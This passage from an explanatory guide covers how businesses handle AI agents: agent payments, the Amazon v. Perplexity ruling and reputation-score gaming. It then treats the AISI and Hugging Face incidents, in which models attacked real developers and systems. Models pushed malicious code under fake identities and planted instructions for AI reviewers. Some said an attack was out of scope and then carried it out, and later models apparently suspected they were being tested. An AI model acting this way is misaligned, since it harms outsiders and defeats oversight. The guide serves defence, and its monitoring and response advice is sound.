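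4. The assistant submits the token. The bank checks that it belongs to this assistant and covers $54, then approves the payment.
5. The shop stores the records and sends the seal.

| | Can prove | Can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Which operator's agent asked, what the shop offered, and that the customer's phone approved it | That the customer understood the order |
| Bank | That the cardholder authorised the assistant and the payment kept to the token's limits | That the seal was the right part |
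| Customer | The limits they set and the goods and price the shop promised | Why the assistant chose this seal |

If the seal doesn't fit, these records narrow down the cause. The intent mandate shows whether the customer named the wrong pump, and the cart shows whether the shop listed the seal as suitable for a P40. If both are correct, the assistant probably made the mistake. The signatures don't settle who then bears the cost, which is a legal question.

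Adoption is hard to judge from the schemes' announcements. Google launched its protocol with more than 60 partner organisations, but neither that figure nor Mastercard's Australian launch shows how many purchases agents make.

Large marketplaces have been restricting outside agents. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, as Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* reported. Compliance is voluntary, and the file is mainly meant for programs that collect pages in bulk. Since 20 February 2026, eBay has banned agents that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*. Since 4 March, agents working for Amazon's sellers have had to identify themselves and stop when Amazon asks, according to EcomCrew's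 *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, whose title overstates the policy.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The central question in a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity is whether a customer can let an agent into an account when the platform forbids it. An earlier Perplexity service had bought goods through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon (2025) wrote in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had agreed to stop this and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. Amazon first detected the assistant from Perplexity's Comet browser in the store in early August 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, and Amazon's technical blocks failed.

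Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In the complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon asked that Perplexity be open about its agent and respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in private customer accounts. Perplexity replied that login details stayed on customers' own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

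On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Comet had its users' permission but also needed Amazon's, which it didn't have, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A 2016 precedent, Facebook v. Power Ventures, supported this view. In that case, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold in March before it took effect.

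On appeal, Perplexity argued that none of its computers had contacted Amazon's and that any intention to enter an account was the customer's. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant inside password-protected pages, and that Perplexity had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

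On 4 August, a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) sets out the reasoning. The CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, which means entering it. The browser on the customer's computer requests pages from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions. The assistant is a tool, however advanced, so the customer is the one who enters Amazon's computers. The panel added that the CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts should resolve doubts against liability, and that Amazon's reading could expose customers to prosecution. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but the claim under it failed for the same reason.

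The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two laws, given the evidence so far about how Comet works. It did not give customers a right to send agents wherever they like, and it left other kinds of claim open. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In a comment included in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. A customer who sends an agent may therefore still be breaking a contract. WSGR Data Advisor's lawyers also advise agent providers to avoid direct connections between their servers and other companies' sites. An agent that logs in from its provider's data centre could therefore fare worse than Comet.

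MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case had meanwhile gone back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. If Amazon can show that Comet doesn't work as the panel described, the hacking claims could become stronger again. As of that filing, no court had decided whether Amazon's terms could keep Comet out.

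The manufacturer's shop is safest if its terms state which tasks agents may perform and how they must identify themselves. Customers should have to accept those terms when they open an account. The shop shouldn't count on hacking law to enforce them, and courts outside the western United States may decide differently from those within it.

### How open to be

Amazon's next dispute shows how a platform's security concerns can overlap with its commercial interests. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that Amazon's main objections were that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, scrapes account data, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

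Any shop could reasonably share the first three concerns, but the fourth has more to do with Amazon's business. Eric Seufert, an analyst quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, argued that retailers block agents to control the customer relationship and earn money from advertising. Amazon also offers its own shopping assistants, so blocking others protects it from competition. The appeals court gave weight to this argument and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

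A general ban can also shut out people who need an agent because they can't easily read a screen or use a mouse, and the shop has no good way to tell them apart from other agent users. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned the court that Amazon's reading of the law would also discourage journalists and researchers who collect information from websites in the public interest.

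The case for restriction is strongest where an agent can cause large-scale harm. An agent with a list of stolen passwords can try thousands of accounts at an online shop, and the shop pays for the servers that handle the requests. Limits on login attempts and pages per minute can prevent much of this without a ban. But the shop still won't know whom to contact when an agent misbehaves, which is a good reason to require identification.

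Operators have little reason to identify their agents if a shop then blocks them, as Amazon wanted to do with Comet. A shop that wants operators to identify their agents honestly has to offer something in return, such as a faster interface or higher limits. Goldman sees no easy legal answer. If every website can enforce its own conditions, people risk breaking rules they have never read, but site operators also need the power to keep out hostile visitors.

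### How agents can game reputation scores

A shop might also check a reputation score for a stranger's agent, built from ratings by other businesses or agents. Such scores are easy to manipulate when creating new identities takes as little effort as it did on Moltbook. If one operator creates 20 agents and has each rate all the others favourably, the agents produce 380 ratings without any honest business taking part.

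An operator can also earn a good score honestly and then exploit it. It might pay promptly for 200 purchases of $5, then file $4,000 of false refund claims with 20 shops in one afternoon, before any shop lowers the operator's rating. It can then start again under a new name. A fraudster can skip the first stage by buying an established agent, and a competitor can damage an honest agent's score with false complaints.

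The shop can make this less profitable by counting only ratings from completed payments and weighting them by value. In the example, the 200 small purchases would justify a refund limit of perhaps $20, not $200. Ratings should attach to a verified operator, so that the operator can't erase its record by using a new agent. A change of owner should reset the score. The shop should also ignore ratings between agents with the same operator, though it can't always detect the connection.

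These rules favour large operators with long records. An honest newcomer could instead leave a deposit that covers its refund limit, and the shop would return the deposit after 90 days without a dispute.

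## Keeping one's own agents from harming outsiders

Suppose the manufacturer is running short of bearings and a buyer tells its purchasing agent to find 500 by Friday. The agent could reserve stock at six distributors and cancel five of the reservations, message a warehouse clerk every ten minutes, or invent a rival customer to rush a seller. All of this would serve the permitted goal within the spending limit. The clerk and the distributors never agreed to deal with the agent, and they can't read its instructions or switch it off. The manufacturer can do both, so it is responsible for protecting them.

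Agents can cause such harm without an attacker. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) mentions an internal statistics project at Anthropic in which a Claude model bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. The best-documented case is much more serious and happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models.

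### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

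Most of the 19 actions were part of one line of activity. In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then detected that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and searched there for a project whose software the machine might download. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, submitted a change containing malicious code, and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user.

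An outside developer opened some of the agent's code on an isolated machine and warned the maintainers. In response, the agent created another fake person to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake", appeared to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused the change. The agent kept pressing until it had used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process, and the run ended.

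In other runs, agents tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers and to log in to a real developer's account. One agent left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and gave details of accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned actions had started on Saturday 25 July, so they went uncontained for up to three days. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

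The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. Some task instructions also wrongly prohibited the intended solution, which made the task nearly impossible by permitted means. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in this set-up. However, the errors in the instructions only partly explain this behaviour, because some agents did the same even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI's models had also caused the Hugging Face intrusion during similar tests.

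### What the rates can be used for

Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs (2.9%), which leaves nine for Mythos 5 out of its 43 (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. The other five models had none in 44 runs. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how often AISI happened to run each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would have gone wrong at the same rate, compared with three or four for GPT-5.6 Sol.

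The 21% is also imprecise. If the runs had been independent, nine out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. They weren't fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

Neither figure predicts how often a commercial agent will do something similar. A purchasing agent isn't asked to break into anything, its task is usually possible, and it normally runs with the provider's safeguards on. Most firms also can't buy Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers it only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety filters built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. The invited customers' conditions are the closest to those in AISI's test.

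The incident rate per task is probably far lower in commercial use, but businesses run far more tasks. A rate a thousand times lower than 8.2% would mean about one incident in 12,000 tasks. A firm whose agents handled 500 tasks a day would then have an incident roughly every 24 days. Nobody has measured the real rate, so this example only illustrates why a firm shouldn't dismiss a low rate.

### What the researchers replayed

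AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up on 23 October. Both took the record of the worst run, changed parts of it and let the model continue from there, with simulated responses in place of the real internet.

AISI's version, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), starts just before the agent submits the malicious code. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the full history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In a further version, they added a section telling the model not to attack. Anthropic started some replays before the attack and others during it or later. Its figures below are as Bot Mutiny reports them.

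| Starting point | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Early (Anthropic) | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early (Anthropic) | The model's own earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began it in 13% |
| Middle or late (Anthropic) | Nothing | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late (Anthropic) | The record showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
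| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | 16 clarifications | Continued in all 25 replays |
| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The studies seem to disagree about whether making the harm clear to the model helps, perhaps because they mostly tested this at different times. Before the attack had begun, a reminder of possible harm worked well. After that, information about the victims made almost no difference, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a kind of "momentum". Timing may not be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own reasoning and AISI's changed a summary.

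AISI also questioned Mythos 5 directly. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when the researchers resumed the task from the same point. Five other models also frequently showed this mismatch between answers and actions, though for three of them it mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

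Mythos 5 often concluded, in the reasoning it wrote before acting, that the maintainer was simulated. When asked why, it gave poor reasons: 90% of its answers cited a settings file for an AI coding tool, which many human developers also have. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They think this is a form of motivated reasoning, possibly because training rewarded finished tasks, but they couldn't examine the training to check.

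### How newer models behaved

In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. AISI went beyond the original incident, building 100 simulated security challenges, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to that target, and the main reason the models gave in their reasoning when they didn't.

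| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

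GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking was easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that the company suggests better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the later models behaved better because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, whereas the later models did so much more often. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in real use. OpenAI's successive models scored worse, but GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% is also hard to interpret.

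Pre-release tests hadn't predicted any of this. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. A firm should therefore repeat its tests after changing models, even if the provider describes the new model as equally safe.

### Why written instructions are not enough

Nobody told the agents in the original incident to leave outsiders alone, so the incident isn't evidence that they ignore such orders. The replays are better evidence, and they suggest that the order is well worth giving. The 16 clarifications alone never stopped Mythos 5, but adding the prohibition usually did. A firm should therefore tell its agent what it must not do, rather than describe the situation and expect the agent to work that out.

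Three failures in 25 is still far too many for an action that could harm a stranger. AISI put its prohibition in the summary, and the same words might work better in the operator's standing instructions, where they would normally go. But XenoSpectrum reports that in 10 Mythos 5 runs the task instructions wrongly put part of the test network out of bounds, and in seven of them the model tried to attack it anyway. No outsider was involved, and the forbidden part was the intended route, but the model had no way of knowing that.

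A firm cannot check its instructions by asking the agent whether it understands them. Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then do the opposite. The firm has to put the agent in a realistic situation where breaking an instruction would help it finish its task, and observe what it does.

### A procedure for outgoing actions

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests before it resumed most of its testing in the autumn. An ordinary business can adapt these measures in seven steps. The settings and costs below are rough examples for a purchasing agent that takes about 100 outgoing actions a day.

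| Step | Setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Justify internet access | Supplier sites and email only; the stock and budget agents get neither | An hour per agent, repeated when its job changes |
| List permitted destinations | 60 supplier sites for reading, 12 of them also for orders | Two days to set up and ten minutes per new supplier; the agent misses cheaper sellers that aren't listed |
| State who and what is out of bounds | Everyone except listed sales contacts | Half an hour to write; more tasks come back unfinished |
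| Watch actions as they occur | Software checks each message, order and upload before it leaves | A few seconds and an extra model call per action; about two false alarms a day |
| Cap accounts and spending | No new accounts, two open reservations, $5,000 a day | A buyer opens accounts by hand, and some urgent orders wait |
| Name someone who can stop the agent | The shift supervisor or a deputy | No orders when neither is on duty; a drill every three months |
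| Notify affected outsiders | Within 24 hours of discovery | A few hours of staff time per incident, and some embarrassment |

*Internet access.* AISI's agents had internet access so that they could download tools. A firm can often meet such a need without giving its agent access, for example by having ordinary software fetch the suppliers' price lists every night. The agent then works with prices up to a day old, which matters little for bearings but may matter a lot for air freight.

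*Destinations.* A list of permitted sites wouldn't have been enough in AISI's case if the list had included GitHub, which many agents have good reason to read. The list should therefore set separate permissions for reading and writing, so that the agent can open a distributor's catalogue but can't register, post a comment or upload a file there. The firm's network gateway has to enforce this, because a rule that exists only in the prompt has the weaknesses just described. Some sites use the same type of request for a search as for an order, and for those the agent needs a tool that can only search.

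*People and systems out of bounds.* Listing the people and systems the agent may contact, and forbidding all others, is safer than listing the forbidden ones. In a few answers, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the list of forbidden targets didn't mention him or anyone like him. The instructions also need to tell the agent what to do if it can't complete the task. An instruction such as "If you can't find 500 bearings from these suppliers, stop and tell the buyer" makes an impossible task less dangerous. Someone should check beforehand that the task can normally be done within the limits, as AISI now does.

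*Live monitoring.* AISI's general security monitoring detected the traffic but was not designed to track the agents' actions. The simplest place to monitor a business agent is the software that carries out the model's chosen steps. This software can briefly hold each outgoing action and check it against fixed rules, such as a requirement that the recipient be on the list. A second model can then check the wording for false claims or undue pressure.

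The second model should judge the action itself and not accept the agent's explanation for it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning made it look justified. (Anthropic says the live safeguards on Fable 5 would have flagged the AISI attack immediately.) The firm should still log the reasoning as evidence, which the second model can use to raise an alarm but never to cancel one.

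Searching the logs later is a poor substitute for preventing harm, because a search can miss incidents and even a perfect one comes too late for the people affected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff discovered only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Few firms could afford a search of that size.

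In the worst AISI run, the attack ended when the token budget ran out, before anyone had stopped it. A smaller budget would have ended it sooner. A business can also cap its agents' contact with outsiders directly. For example, it might let the purchasing agent send a person at most two unanswered messages, and none after a refusal. The agent should use a single identity that names the manufacturer and makes clear that an agent is writing. Like the spending limits, these caps should apply to all of the firm's agents combined.

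The person in charge needs the authority to stop the agent without asking the purchasing department. Stopping it means cutting its network access, revoking its credentials, cancelling queued messages and halting every copy. AISI ended all the runs during its incident, not only the suspicious one. Someone needs to be on call whenever the agent is running, including at weekends, which is when AISI's incident began. The firm can also have the software suspend the agent automatically, for example after two blocked actions in an hour.

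The firm should save the logs, find the cause and start again with an empty context, rather than correct the agent and let it carry on. Restarting loses the work, but in the late replays Mythos 5 hardly ever changed course once the attack was under way. The firm should also delete any notes and close any accounts the stopped agent left behind, so that the next agent can't use them.

*Notification.* AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Before publishing, it told GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users involved, and contacted other affected parties. Notification took longer after one of Anthropic's models, during a test, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

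The manufacturer's notice can be short. It should state what the agent did and when, which names and addresses it used, what it may have left behind, and whom to call. If the agent placed false reservations with a distributor, the distributor needs to know right away which ones to release, even if the manufacturer doesn't yet understand the cause.

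## Detecting and investigating an attack by an agent

An organisation under attack by someone else's agent can't read the agent's instructions and may not know who runs it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was in that position in July 2026. Its staff could see thousands of commands in their systems but couldn't tell where the intruder came from. OpenAI was running the agents and didn't yet know that they were attacking another company.

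### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had left an OpenAI test environment and were looking for the test's solutions on other companies' systems. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on 27 July and quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. For the first two days, the agents mostly worked outside Hugging Face's systems. They spent about two and a half days inside them, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

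The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload, and flaws in the processing software let this one read stored secrets and then run commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the times of the main steps on Saturday 11 July. By 19:53 the agents had full control of one machine. At 21:23 they joined the company's internal network with a stolen key. At 22:43 they found a credential for a shared account that somebody had mistakenly given administrator rights over several clusters, or groups of servers. They spent Sunday exploring the internal network and source code. On Monday the security team cut their network access.

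The agents opened only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. Dubach warns against treating this as the full extent of the intrusion. The agents also read an internal database, records of searches and a stored secret containing 136 keys, although Hugging Face's controls refused 84 other operations on secret stores. The agents could also have changed source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes and no tampered models or packages.

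noze reports that different security tools at Hugging Face raised alerts during the attack, but nothing prioritised or connected them in time. Software that uses a language model to sort alerts eventually made the connection, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the company published that notice on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

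### What the pace means for a security team

The recovered actions cover just under 108 hours, so the agents took about 160 actions an hour on average. The daily totals that noze reports are more useful than this average.

| Day | Recovered actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
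| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

If a team reviewed its alerts every day at 09:00 UTC, an intruder working at this pace would take about 3,900 actions between reviews, on average. Sunday's review would have come 13 hours after the agents took full control of the first machine and 10 hours after they gained administrator rights. A team that worked only on weekdays would have reviewed the alerts a day later, on Monday.

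The agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of a machine, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). If the first foothold comes at a random time of day, a daily review has only about a one-in-five chance of falling within a period that short. An hourly check would fall within it four or five times, but someone would still have to recognise the signs of an attack.

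An alarm set to go off at 250 actions an hour would have caught Saturday's burst but missed Sunday, when the agents were using stolen credentials at about the average pace. Friday was the quietest full day because the agents were looking for a way in, which is when a defender would most like to notice them. Many of the 17,600 actions took place on other companies' computers, where Hugging Face couldn't have seen them. It is therefore better to base alarms on what an account does than on how many actions it takes. For example, the system should alert someone immediately the first time an account reads a store of passwords, even if the account has done nothing else all day.

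According to SANS, a security training organisation, each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation. The manufacturer could add up such signals by giving points to unusual events, such as two for a login at an odd hour, three for a first visit to a database and four for a refused request for a password. If an account or machine collected eight points within 24 hours, the software would phone the person on call. The manufacturer would need to adjust the points for a few weeks to keep false alarms manageable. An intruder who keeps changing accounts can stay below each account's limit, so the software should also keep a total for the whole network.

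SANS also recommends decoys, because agents can't easily tell a real credential or system from a fake one. The manufacturer could leave the password for an unused account in a shared folder, labelled "supplier payments". Any attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of an intruder, and the decoy costs almost nothing. Staff who run security scans need to know about the decoy, or they will set off false alarms.

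### Reconstructing thousands of actions

One person reading 17,600 actions at one minute each would need about seven working weeks. Investigators therefore group actions into operations. If an intruder lists the files in a folder, opens three of them and tries the passwords inside on the finance system, those steps form one operation. Investigators look for actions close in time that share an account, a machine or a stolen file. For each operation, they record what the intruder tried, whether it worked and what it gave access to.

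Hugging Face sorted the attacking agent's actions into about 6,280 clusters. Reading them at a minute each would take more than 100 hours. Its staff used language models to build the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real effects from decoy activity, which took hours instead of the usual days. People can then concentrate on the operations that succeeded and check the models' conclusions against the original records.

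The company also had unusually good evidence. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer they had used as a base, and matched them with its own. Most victims won't have such evidence, but they can ask the company that hosts such a computer to preserve its records, which it may otherwise delete within days.

Some of the evidence was hard to read because the agents had compressed and disguised the data they sent out. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets found by decoding the traffic first. If the manufacturer relied on a simple search in a similar case with 100 stolen passwords, it would replace 25 and leave 75 in use. If it can't decode some of the traffic, it should replace every credential the intruder could have reached.

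Agents also leave misleading traces unintentionally. SANS describes logs full of the agents' monologues and pieces of test code that looked like attack tools. An agent's note reporting success is only a lead until the affected system's own log confirms it.

### Separating machines from people, and finding the operator

A steady pace through the night, hundreds of slightly different attempts and near-instant reactions to errors suggest a machine. Long pauses suggest a person, but an agent may also pause while it waits for a slow program. In many intrusions, a person probably chooses the targets and an agent carries out the attack.

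The response depends more on whether the activity was authorised, because staff use agents too. Securitricks' *Untangling a Linux Incident With an OpenAI Twist* (2026) describes an employee who noticed something wrong with a computer and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix it while attackers were still active on it. Codex's commands set off security alerts and were hard to tell apart from the attackers'. Investigators can distinguish an authorised agent's activity more easily if every agent has its own account and a log that records the task and who requested it. Staff should also know not to use an agent to fix a computer they believe is compromised.

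Finding the operator was harder still. The agents had used public services and other people's accounts, so the addresses in Hugging Face's logs led to companies and customers who had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face first said only that the attack seemed to come from software built for security research. On 30 July it corrected its account of the outside parties to say that the maintainers of the ExploitGym benchmark had played no part in running the test that used it.

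OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face through the stolen credentials, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI. On 16 July OpenAI saw the disclosure of the attack and asked whether it had affected OpenAI. Three days later a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI made the connection on 16 July, from the disclosure itself. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

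In Willison's account, a week passed between the last recorded action and the identification of the operator. A victim can shorten this delay by listing hashes of the credentials the intruder used, with the times they were used. A suspected operator can then search its own records for matches without receiving any working passwords.

### When commercial models refuse to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. Its staff had to submit many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The credentials in the logs therefore never left the company.

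These filters also hinder attackers, and Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against them. Some providers let approved security teams use models with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme after the incident. But approval takes time, so a firm should apply before it needs access. It should also have a second option in case the provider is unavailable or the logs are too sensitive to send out.

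A model that analyses attack logs reads text the attacker wrote, so it is also exposed to prompt injection. It should work on copies of the logs, without internet access or passwords. A small firm that can't run a large model can contract with an incident response company and ask which model that company uses to analyse attack records.

The manufacturer could make the following arrangements before an incident.

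| Arrangement | How to check that it works |
|---|---|
| A person on call at all hours who can disconnect systems without asking a manager | Ring them on a Sunday |
| Logs that are copied at once to a store the firm's ordinary accounts can't change | Try to delete an entry with an administrator's account |
| A model that will analyse attack records | Give it the log of an old incident or a security test |
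| A list of every credential each important machine can reach | Pick a machine and see whether the list takes less than ten minutes |
| A way for responders to talk outside the company's systems | Hold a drill with the usual chat service switched off |
| Contacts at partners, vendors and the main AI companies | Send a test message every six months |

The fifth arrangement is easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. An intruder with that access might be able to read the responders' plans.

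### The order of the response

Suppose the manufacturer learns on a Saturday evening that somebody is using its purchasing agent's account to copy supplier contracts. The table gives an order for the response steps, with some example times.

| Step | Start within | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | 10 minutes | Logs and copies of the machines are out of the intruder's reach |
| Isolate | 15 minutes | No affected machine can send or receive anything |
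| Revoke credentials | 30 minutes | Someone has tried each old credential and the service has refused it |
| Warn connected organisations | 4 hours | Each named contact has confirmed the warning |
| Contact the suspected operator | An hour after finding a plausible name | The operator has stopped the agent or shown that it belongs to someone else |
| Restore | After the first three steps | Rebuilt systems have passed their checks |

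*Preserving evidence.* Wiping a machine at once would destroy the record of what the intruder took. A responder can pause a virtual machine, which software simulates on a larger computer, and keep its memory and files exactly as they were. The team shouldn't delay isolation to make a perfect copy, since at Saturday's rate an agent would take about 50 more actions in ten minutes.

The team should isolate all affected machines at the same time. The agents at Hugging Face had spread to 11 machines and set their programs to restart automatically, so cleaning the machines one by one might have let the agents return. If the team doesn't know how far the intruder has got, it may have to disconnect a whole office or service. The manufacturer should decide beforehand which systems it can do without for a day.

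The manufacturer has to isolate the infected laptop before revoking the stolen token. If the laptop is still running when the token stops working, malware like Tensorlake's may destroy files, and the manufacturer could lose evidence along with them.

The responder should pause a virtual machine, or cut the power to a physical one, before revoking the token. Unplugging the network cable may not be enough, because a program that can't reach the service might treat the token as revoked and start deleting files. Cutting the power loses whatever was in memory but saves the disk. If a machine can't be stopped, for example because it controls a furnace, the manufacturer should copy the important files and then revoke the token anyway.

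The intruder may also have stolen what it needs to create new credentials. noze reports that the agents at Hugging Face obtained a key used to sign identity tokens and could then issue themselves valid tokens. Revoking individual tokens would have achieved little because the agents could issue more, so the key itself had to be revoked.

*Warnings.* The manufacturer should warn partners without waiting to understand the cause, as it should when its own agent has harmed an outsider. Its first notice should also state which shared credentials or data the intruder could reach, what the recipient should do now and when the next update will come, and should label anything uncertain. Hugging Face's first notice advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity, though the company had not yet established whether anyone's data was affected. The company also reported the incident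 to the police and other law enforcement agencies. The manufacturer should send warnings to a phone number or address it already holds, since an intruder can send false ones from a stolen mailbox.

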